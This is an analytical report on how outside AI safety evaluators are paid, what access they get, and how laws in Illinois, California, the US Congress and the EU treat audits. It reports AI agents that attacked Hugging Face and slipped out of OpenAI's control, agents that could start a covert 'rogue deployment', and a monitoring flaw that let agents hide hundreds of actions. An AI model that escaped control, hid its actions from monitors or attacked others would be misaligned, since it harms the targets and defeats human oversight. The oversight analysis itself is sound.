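Whoever runs the pool also needs the right incentives. Mathis and his co-authors favour a "platform-pays" model, in which a central platform stands between the borrower and the agency. A cloud provider would be a poor choice of platform for AI if it earned a fee on each sale, even though it already handles payments and sells several developers' models. *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard* (Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin, 2025) shows that a platform that earns commission has an incentive to inflate sellers' ratings, because higher ratings bring more sales. Amazon would likewise earn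 more if Claude received a favourable verdict.

Credit rating agencies are an example of how hard it is to replace a payment system that the paying companies are used to. In 2019 and 2020, more than a decade after the financial crisis, the US Securities and Exchange Commission held several meetings about other ways to pay the agencies. *Credit Rating Agencies* (Mandel, 2020) still described payment by the borrower as the current model, and defended it as transparent and kept in check by the agencies' need to protect their reputations.

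### If a second evaluator checked the first

Re-checks raise q, the chance of exposure, which is otherwise very low because disasters are rare. If re-checks exposed one in five dishonest reports, that alone would put an evaluator with five equal clients exactly at the break-even point in the table. Adding assignment would move the evaluator far past that point.

Having a second team repeat some of the inspections needn't cost much. The permanent team of 20 in the earlier estimate cost about $24 million a year, so repeating a fifth of its work would add roughly $5 million, or somewhat more if the second team had to learn the developer's systems first.

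Some evaluation work is easy to repeat. If an evaluator reports that a model completed 40% of a set of hacking tasks, a second evaluator can run the same tasks on the same version of the model. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, writing on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes producing facts about a model from analysing the evidence that a developer or someone else has produced. Analysis is mostly judgement, so two honest evaluators could read the same evidence about a developer's safeguards and reach different conclusions. Their disagreement wouldn't prove that either had been careless.

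The second evaluator also needs to see the evidence the first one saw. Shlegeris points out that some assessors publish conclusions based on private evidence, which they withhold to protect the developer's secrets. Outsiders can't check those conclusions, so the developer would have to let in another team with the same access.

It would also help if the two evaluators weren't competitors. In Gujarat, the colleges that did the re-checks never audited the factories in the trial, so they had no business to win by discrediting an auditor or by going easy on one. There are so few AI evaluators that they might have to check each other, and they could agree to be lenient. A government body such as the UK AI Security Institute would be a better re-checker, at least for developers willing to give it access.

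### If evaluators couldn't sell anything else

After Enron, Congress restricted the other services an auditor may sell to a company it audits. A similar rule for AI would deal with the most obvious problem with Accenture's appointment, because Accenture would have to choose between evaluating Claude and helping companies use it.

Such a rule would still have left Andersen the $25 million it earned from the Enron audit itself. Congress also considered making companies change auditors regularly, which three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported, but left that out of the law.

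Limiting an evaluator's other business too broadly could make it less independent. Suppose an evaluator earns $80 million of profit from testing AI systems for banks and $20 million from five frontier developers, $4 million from each. Each developer provides 4% of its profit. If a rule meant to protect its independence made it give up the banks, each developer's share would rise to 20%, and a threat to leave would be five times as serious. The rule should ban other business with the developers but let the evaluator serve as many unrelated customers as it can find.

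### Dependence on access

Even with all four remedies in place, a developer could still punish an evaluator by showing it less, without stopping any payment. It might delay access to the next model by a week, supply a version with some features missing, or answer questions slowly.

An evaluator that takes no money from developers can still have a financial reason to please them. Suppose donors give an evaluator $20 million a year because it can examine unreleased models from five developers. If one developer shuts it out, its donors may cut their support by a fifth. The evaluator would then lose $4 million, as much as if a fifth of its income had been fees from that developer.

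An evaluator can respond by giving a bad score to any developer that refuses access. This gives developers a reason to grant access, but it makes the scores less credible. Shlegeris gives the example of AI Lab Watch, a website that rated Google poorly on security because Google had disclosed little about it. Some staff at Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, said this made the ratings less credible to them. They knew things about Google's security that the ratings didn't reflect.

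Another answer is for evaluators to need less access. Shlegeris says Redwood doesn't depend much on official relationships with developers, and that losing them would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat". That makes it easier for Redwood to be blunt. But an evaluator that relies on published evidence can't find what a developer has decided not to publish.

Under Gujarat law, a factory that failed to submit an audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity. Even so, roughly 30% of the factories in the trial submitted no audit in a given year, some because they claimed the rules didn't cover them. Auditors also booked their visits in advance, which gave factories time to switch on their pollution controls. A frontier developer has much more control over what its evaluator sees than these factories did, and it can usually turn the evaluator away without breaking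 any law.

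## What access and what sanctions do evaluators have in practice?

Developers can turn evaluators away, so each evaluator has to negotiate what it may see and publish. In 2026 the leading developers showed outsiders more than before, but they kept a lot of control over who got access, what those people saw and how much evidence became public.

### Levels of assurance

The four levels of assurance that Brundage and colleagues propose are a useful yardstick for these deals. The costs are their own loose estimates.

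| Level | Length | Access | What the auditor could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, its written reasoning, a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed training runs | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 | Months at least | Samples of training logs, safety documents, records of decisions, staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
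| 3 | Several years | Any system, process or decision, and internal messages about safety | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | All of the above, plus unannounced inspections and tests of the hardware | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

After three weeks of testing, a level-one auditor might report finding no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. A level-two auditor would also have read the records of the release decision and interviewed the people involved, so it could confirm that the company followed its own rules before releasing the model. An outsider would need at least level-two access to settle whether OpenAI did the loss-of-control assessment that is missing from its public reports.

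Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for every frontier developer and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they want the auditor to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's work. It requires that an evaluator's pay not depend on its findings and that the evaluator disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer. AEF-1 helps readers judge whether to trust what an evaluator reports, while the levels of assurance describe how much the evaluator can find out.

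### METR's investigations

OpenAI has let outside teams test early versions of its models since GPT-4, and METR did much of this work. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations, 12 of which METR carried out in partnership with the developer. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download.

For a broader assessment in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model, including its raw "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes out as it works. They also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, concluded that AI agents at these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without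 human knowledge or permission. METR didn't think the agents could have made one very resistant to the companies' security and monitoring.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR calls this a meaningful improvement on some earlier arrangements. But each company could withdraw without explanation at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. Four companies stayed to the end, but readers would not have heard if a fifth had withdrawn partway through.

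METR acknowledged that it relies on "strong working relationships" with these companies, and it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but an insurer or a customer choosing between Google and OpenAI would have wanted those comparisons.

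The inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face started with less preparation. According to Reuters, METR and Redwood Research first planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the work grew to six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of the agents' transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. Mother Jones reports that, because there was so much material, they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

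OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. Six days is much shorter than even a typical level-one audit, but the access was unusually deep in one respect, as the investigators could read records of a serious incident inside the company.

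### The argument over editorial control

In September 2026, after details of the Hugging Face attack came out, Anthropic pledged to give embedded evaluators employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted evaluators to be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence".

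Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had been asking for much more control than this. Two people familiar with the negotiations said that, as late as 5 October, the companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators could take trade secrets to a competitor.

Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it would redact confidential information but wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports. It said evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

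Developers reasonably fear leaks, because an evaluator who has read one developer's training methods could be very useful to another. But the same facts can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For example, a new training method that competitors would want to learn about might also make a model better at hiding its intentions, which the public would want to know.

One measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would reduce leaks but make evaluators more dependent on the developer where they are embedded.

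Anthropic's distinction between old and new evaluators also places the restriction on the firms with less standing to resist a developer's edits. A new firm would need Anthropic's approval to publish, while an established evaluator such as METR could publish what it likes and has a reputation that would make a dispute embarrassing for Anthropic.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

During these negotiations, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

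Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. He wrote that OpenAI said it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

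OpenAI rejects this account. It says its investigation confirmed that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", and that it fired nobody for raising safety concerns. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that the company also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. OpenAI has not published the evidence, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

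Either way, the dismissals make an evaluator's job harder. An evaluator new to a company relies on employees to point out which records exist and which of them matter. An engineer who has just seen a colleague lose his job, apparently over conversations with METR, will probably say less. OpenAI could make staff less afraid to talk by writing down exactly what they may tell an evaluator, which would also help it enforce its rules on secrets fairly.

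### OpenAI's four agreements

The table compares the terms of OpenAI's agreements of 16 November 2026 with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, as OpenAI and the evaluators have described them. A dash means the announcements and press reports cited here don't give the term.

| | Apollo | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Four months | — | Six weeks | — |
| Scope | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Monitoring and debugging training runs by studying the inside of the model |
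| Pay | — | None | None | — |
| OpenAI approves the evaluator's staff | — | — | Yes | — |
| Access to employees | Those OpenAI selects, though Apollo can suggest others | — | Researchers who can provide context | — |
| Redaction | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | — | Intellectual property and other non-public information | — |
| Escalation | — | — | Executives, then a board committee | — |

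The agreements differ in purpose as well as in length. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish what it learns. Goodfire is closer to a contractor that helps OpenAI build safer models than to an inspector.

METR's assessment covers one run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged that the scope is narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. thezvi notes that METR had also asked to analyse OpenAI's internal incidents. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depends on METR and OpenAI agreeing on its scope.

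Apollo has the longest stay and some of the most detailed rules. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but not merely because the information looks bad. This rule is sensible, but Apollo may find it hard to enforce because it can't easily check OpenAI's reason for withholding a file it has never seen.

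Apollo also can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer tells Apollo that managers ignored a warning, Apollo would have to find the warning in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can still report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

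### Transluce's terms

Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, has published the fullest account of what it agreed to. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce staff will work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December, reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and "reward hacking" (cheating to get a high score on a task).

OpenAI will give the evaluators a handful of models, including at least one that it uses only internally, with raw chains of thought. They can also read safety documents and a large number of transcripts from earlier training and testing. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce says this is not comparable to employee-like access.

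Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing and provides devices and a workspace. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. A developer needs to keep out people who might steal its secrets, but it could use the same power to keep out a researcher who has criticised it. The published terms don't provide for anyone else to review a refusal.

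Transluce controls what its report says, with two exceptions. OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The second exception keeps a lot out of the report. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models, and a developer may use its most capable model internally for months before releasing it. If Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests miss deception in such a model, it can't tell the public.

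However, Transluce will give a complete, unredacted version of its findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also take disputes over access and redactions to OpenAI's executives and to the committee. Senior people at OpenAI will therefore know about a serious problem and couldn't later claim that nobody had warned them, but they can decide whether to act on it.

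Transluce will also report what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It will document its working conditions using AEF-1. Reporting the refusals is a useful safeguard because readers can draw conclusions from them even without seeing the withheld evidence.

The pilot's length fits the first level of the standards set out by Brundage and colleagues, though the access to internal transcripts and safety documents goes somewhat further, towards the second. The two sides plan a broader follow-up assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include how test results influence decisions to release a model.

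### Objections and OpenAI's reply

Many safety researchers thought the agreements fell well short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained that the scopes are very narrow and that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees, who "help you find your blind spots". None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages.

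The three dismissed researchers also consider the agreements a retreat from the promise. They argue that the arrangement makes it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants.

Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on an approved list. OpenAI's spokesperson told NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time.

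OpenAI has a fair point about starting small. A company that has never let outsiders into its training systems will want to learn how to protect its secrets before giving them full access, and no law required OpenAI to sign these agreements. thezvi, who is often very critical of OpenAI, called the four evaluators credible and the investigations valuable. But Altman promised employee-like access without mentioning a trial period, and these terms provide far less.

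The most important gap is that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies. A level-two audit would check this. Even if all four did excellent work, outsiders would still not know whether OpenAI had skipped the loss-of-control assessment.

### What Anthropic has allowed

In September, Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's AI business, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic was then still working out what Faculty could see and how Faculty would report. Anthropic has given METR deep access under a separate arrangement.

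METR worked on Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR saw results from unreleased models and information on training and computing, and that it interviewed staff. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says the redactions removed most of the evidence it found most useful for its conclusions. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to trust its judgement more than it would like.

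Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that explaining exactly what was speeding up the research would be commercially sensitive and would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This is a serious argument, because publishing the details could make the danger worse. But withholding them also benefits Anthropic commercially, and only an outsider allowed to read the redacted passages, such as a government institute, could judge how many of them the argument applies to.

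### Publishing, refusing to endorse and leaving

An evaluator that finds a serious problem can publish it, refuse to endorse the developer's claims, or leave. None of the published terms lets an evaluator stop a training run or a release.

An evaluator can be quite precise about what it refuses to endorse. METR's Frontier Risk Report begins with a statement that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. If a company removed something that mattered, METR could qualify that statement, much as a financial auditor qualifies its opinion on a set of accounts. A qualified audit opinion alarms lenders and investors, who know what it means, but few people yet know what a qualified redaction statement means. Customers also don't need an unqualified statement before buying a model.

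Resigning is a stronger sanction if the evaluator can explain why it left. A resignation over access would make news, especially if the developer had publicly promised that access. But the evaluator would also lose whatever access it still had, and a confidentiality agreement may prevent it from describing what it saw. The developer can then appoint another evaluator.

An evaluator can also warn people who have more power than it does. OpenAI's board committee will receive Transluce's findings, and a cloud provider could agree in advance to act on a named evaluator's findings. Until someone outside the developer commits to act on findings, publication is the main sanction.

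### The price of a harsh report

An evaluator that takes no money and cares only about public safety still has a reason to soften a report, even if the developer makes no threat. Suppose blunt wording would do 5 more units of good now than gentle wording, and another year of access would do 40. If the blunt version cuts the chance of an invitation back from 90% to 70%, it loses 8 units in expectation and gains only 5, so the evaluator does more good by writing the gentle one.

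When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack, they said in their report that the risk of deterring developers from bringing in outsiders after serious incidents had influenced their judgement in drafting, editing and redacting it. They were concerned about more than their own future invitations, because a harsh report on a company that had volunteered for scrutiny might persuade other companies not to volunteer.

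So far, though, METR has kept its access after publishing harsh reports. In May, METR (2026) published a review of part of Anthropic's February risk report and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Three months later, METR was working inside Anthropic with what it called unprecedented access to internal data. McCandlish says this work began earlier in the year, so Anthropic may have agreed to it before reading the review, but it didn't cancel the work afterward. OpenAI also signed another agreement with METR after the Hugging Face report.

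METR is the best-known evaluator in the field, so a developer that dropped it would have to explain itself to reporters, whereas a smaller organisation would be easier to drop. In November, OpenAI gave METR a narrower assignment than METR had asked for. Nothing published shows that the earlier report was the reason, and a company might also narrow a proposal to save its engineers' time.

### When findings change what a developer does

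METR and Redwood spent three weeks in July and August 2026 testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the system. OpenAI says it has since fixed all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards it had in use, but the evaluators haven't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

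Publication probably had little to do with the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page private report, while the public got a broad summary in October, ten weeks after the work ended. The evaluators had agreed that OpenAI could redact the summary and that they couldn't independently disclose the redactions. Private findings can be enough when the developer and the public want the same thing. Here, OpenAI wanted a monitoring system that works, and it could make the repairs without delaying a product.

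METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk reports has had less effect. In May, METR published objections to the February report, including that it overlooked the possibility of a substantial early speed-up in AI research. Even after that criticism, the risk report Anthropic published in August did not give readers an accurate picture. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR compared the August report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

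The November report has not visibly slowed Anthropic down either. McCandlish agreed with many of its conclusions and promised further safety and security measures and a report on where Anthropic stands relative to its own policy. His statement did not mention slowing down. METR's Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed a threshold in that policy, but Anthropic itself decides whether it has.

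This finding may not even have hurt Anthropic with investors, since those considering its share offering may be pleased to read that its models are improving so quickly. Publishing a finding hurts a developer only if readers it depends on dislike what they learn. Customers would probably react much more strongly to a report that a model leaks their data.

The punishment also has to exceed the developer's gain from the breach. Suppose that skipping a test lets a developer release a model two weeks early, and that the model raises sales by 10%. At Anthropic's sales of roughly $900 million a week, skipping the test would bring in about $180 million. If a published finding would cost 1% of a year's sales, or about $460 million, a developer that expected to be found out would run the test.

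Restrictions on evaluators can reverse that result. If the evaluator has a 50% chance of noticing the missing test, and then a 50% chance of being able to publish enough evidence to convince customers, the expected loss falls to about $115 million and skipping the test becomes profitable. Better access raises the first chance and fewer redactions raise the second, so a developer that grants deep access but keeps most of the evidence private may have given up less than it seems.

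Competition can make publicity more effective. Altman promised employee-like access in response to Anthropic's pledge, while the Hugging Face attack was still in the news. No evaluator could have forced him to promise this. Two months later, with less pressure from the news and the details left to private negotiation, OpenAI agreed to much less access than he had promised.

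## Can law and insurance make monitoring worth its cost?

From January 2028, Illinois will require the largest frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Until then, a developer that turns away American evaluators usually breaks no law, and a cloud provider that ignores a breach of safety conditions risks little of its own money.

Laws can change a monitor's financial incentives in three ways. Mandatory audits create paying customers for monitoring, including developers that don't want it. Liability makes a monitor pay for more of the harm from disasters it could have prevented. Legal protection lowers the expected cost of enforcement, because a supplier that suspends a customer has less reason to fear a lawsuit.

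In the invented example, a breach costs the cloud provider $200 million on average, and a month's suspension costs it $250 million. For monitoring to be profitable, liability would have to raise the provider's share of the harm from 5% to about 9.6%, or legal protection would have to cut the cost of a suspension to about $67 million. Legal protection alone probably can't cut the cost that far, since most of the $250 million is lost profit. It would help more with a contract like Amazon's, where the provider may fear losing ten years of payments over a wrongful suspension more than it fears losing a month's profit.

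### An annual audit in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits of developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that the audit requirement goes significantly beyond the California and New York laws on frontier AI.

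The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's rules, which include a requirement that developers follow their own published frameworks. An auditor under this law in 2026 would have had good reason to look for OpenAI's missing loss-of-control assessment. The developer must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it has published, but it can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read the documents on its premises.

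A developer can make its audit easier by promising less. The act lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including the risks of using models internally, but mostly lets the developer decide how strict to be about each.

The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. It can't make the payment depend on the results, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The act doesn't define "financial interest". If courts take it to mean only ownership, Accenture could audit Anthropic while continuing to sell services based on Claude. No public body approves the auditors or repeats their work, whereas Gujarat's old system, which let factories hire lenient auditors, at least made those auditors renew a certificate.

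The developer must publish the report within 30 days of receiving it, with redactions to protect matters such as trade secrets and security. The attorney general, the only official who can sue for penalties, also gets the redacted version and may have to use other powers to see the rest. But a developer would struggle to argue that the absence of a promised assessment was a trade secret.

The fine for breaking a framework is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. This makes almost no difference in the previous section's example, where skipping a test earned a developer $180 million. A published finding would have cost it $460 million in sales. The audit therefore has to deter mainly through publicity, which would work if the chance of finding and publishing the breach were above about 39%. That chance was 25% with a restricted evaluator. An auditor with a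 legal right to the records could plausibly do better if it was willing to find and publish breaches.

### California's lists of auditors

California passed two laws about auditors in September 2026, but neither makes a frontier developer hire one.

SB 813 requires a state agency to set rules by January 2028 for approving "independent verification organizations". To qualify, an organisation must show technical expertise, sound methods and no operational or management dependence on the companies it assesses. It may accept a market-rate fee from them if the fee doesn't depend on the result. The agency will also set procedures for suspending or ending an approval, for example over a conflict of interest or a false statement in an audit report. The office of Sen. McNerney, the law's author, calls the framework voluntary.

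A developer might volunteer for an assessment if it brought legal protection. An early version of SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence against some injury claims. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A developer could show a jury a good report, but the plaintiff could still argue that the auditor had missed the problem.

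This modest benefit may be better than a full defence, which would make developers want a certificate even if nobody believed it. Developers have some reason to choose a reputable auditor, because a jury can ignore a report from one it doesn't trust. But the benefit may be too small to persuade many developers to pay for an assessment.

The other law, AB 1405, covers auditors who check compliance with California law. From January 2029, they must join a public register before offering or selling such audits. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), they can't audit their own work, negotiate for a job with the audited company during the audit, or have a business relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. That last rule seems to fit Accenture's situation better than the Illinois one does. Licensed accountants may follow their profession's rules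 instead.

An auditor that breaks these rules can lose its registration and with it the right to sell covered audits in California. But the state relies mostly on complaints to discover misconduct, and the full audit report goes to the audited company, which is unlikely to complain that its auditor was too lenient.

According to Citizen Portal, the California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier draft of the law, arguing that AI auditing lacks objective standards and that without them a register "will promote inconsistent or questionable audit quality". The final law requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards where suitable ones exist, which leaves this problem largely unsolved for the most novel dangers.

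### The federal bill and the European code

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would go much further than any of the state laws. Its backers include three Republicans and three Democrats, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Rep. Obernolte's office, 2026).

The bill would require large developers to have an annual compliance audit, similar to the one in Illinois. Very large developers, with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years, would also need an assessment by a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the developer had followed its safety measures and whether those measures were good enough. Under the bill, measures are good enough if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic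 risk. Two competent verifiers could disagree widely about this because nobody can reliably quantify either the benefits or the risk.

The bill was still in committee in September, when *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that its sponsor hoped for a hearing in November. Democrats then won both chambers of Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If the bill hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to start again. The office of its Democratic co-author says the bill would federalise the state frontier laws, so Illinois's audit might never take effect in its present form.

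The EU relies on a voluntary code backed by a law with large fines. Developers that sign the safety chapter of its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) agree to let independent outside evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. They can skip outside testing if the model resembles one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search early and can't find a qualified evaluator. The developer chooses the evaluator and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

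The European Commission can check that decision, because the AI Act lets it appoint its own experts to evaluate a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with Anthropic's sales rate in the second quarter of 2026, 3% would be about $1.4 billion, several hundred times the highest fine in Illinois.

| Scheme | Who must have an assessment | Who approves the evaluator | Who chooses and pays | What can follow a bad assessment |
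|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Nobody | The developer | A redacted public report, and fines of up to $3 million for breaking its framework |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | A state agency | A developer that wants an assessment, which may pay for it | A court may consider the audit |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody | A state register, from 2029 | The audited company may pay | A report to the audited company |
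| FRONTIER Act bill | Large developers (annual audit) and very large ones (licensed assessment too) | The Commerce Department, for licensed assessments | The developer hires both | Recommended fixes, and emergency restrictions if a catastrophe looks imminent |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with models that pose systemic risk | Nobody | The developer | The developer reconsiders the risk, and the Commission can investigate and fine it |

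The White House Accord on Super Intelligence commits companies to less than any compulsory audit would. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but that the accord is voluntary and creates no legal duty. It could still bring auditors some work well before 2028, including at Google, Meta and xAI, over which cloud providers have little leverage. But a company that dislikes its auditor's first report can dismiss the auditor or leave the accord without paying a fine.

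### Would licensed evaluators compete to be lenient?

The FRONTIER Act's licences resemble a proposal in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. A government would decide what result it wanted, such as an acceptably low risk of a catastrophe, and license private regulators to achieve it. Every developer would have to hire one. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government would withdraw the licences of those whose results weren't good enough. Hadfield and Clark expect this to bring more money and technical skill into regulation than governments can provide alone.

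One objection is that a developer will choose the most lenient regulator, and competition between credit rating agencies suggests that this is a serious danger. Hadfield and Clark reply that leniency won't be profitable if it makes a regulator lose its licence. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, likewise praises the FRONTIER Act for letting the government revoke a licence when a verifier's work "does not hold up in the field".

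Whether that reply succeeds depends on how soon the government notices a careless verifier. If it waits for disasters, the verifier will probably keep its licence for many years. By the earlier estimate, a verifier would need about $670 million at stake to make a careful $2 million evaluation worthwhile, and few licences would be worth that much. If officials repeated some of its tests, $10 million might be enough. The bill would let Commerce revoke a licence before any disaster if a model's safeguards prove inadequate, but officials would have to check them.

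The bill also lets a verifier keep its licence after a failure if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer didn't make. This is fair, because verifiers can't force a developer to follow their advice. But it also gives them a reason to list every weakness they can think of, so that the report covers whatever goes wrong. The developer will then have trouble telling which recommendations matter.

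There may also be too few verifiers for the threat to be believable. If Commerce licensed three and revoked one's licence, the other two would have to take on its clients, and very large developers might not get their assessments on time. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter amuse on X, warns that such a shortage could shut out new developers. It notes that the bill requires the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to study the market's capacity every year.

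Josh Gottheimer, a House Democrat, wants the government to review the most advanced models itself, according to the same newsletter. This would remove the competition for clients. But the government would have to recruit the experts METR already struggles to hire, and a president who opposed regulation could tell the reviewing agency to approve everything.

### Suing the developer

California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows how far a state can get by holding only the developer responsible. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed it on 16 November 2026, four months after the attack on Hugging Face. His office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but chose to test them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

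The suit uses laws much older than frontier AI. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning it unreasonably endangers the public, and that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about its safety. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that he wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

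A large judgment could change how every developer runs its tests, and a court order could impose requirements that OpenAI has so far been free to refuse. Developers that fear similar suits may also buy more outside testing to find problems early and show they took care.

But the state is finding it hard to learn what happened. Bonta's office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but hasn't answered detailed questions about those incidents. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the complaint describes OpenAI's response to subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general and will keep doing so. If the state has this much trouble after a famous incident, even with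 subpoena powers, it will probably never hear about a skipped test that caused no harm.

Taking away profits is also a weak deterrent when breaches are hard to find. Suppose skipping a test earns a developer $180 million and the state finds out half the time. If the only penalty is to hand over the $180 million, the developer still gains $90 million on average. The penalty would have to be at least twice the profit to eliminate that gain.

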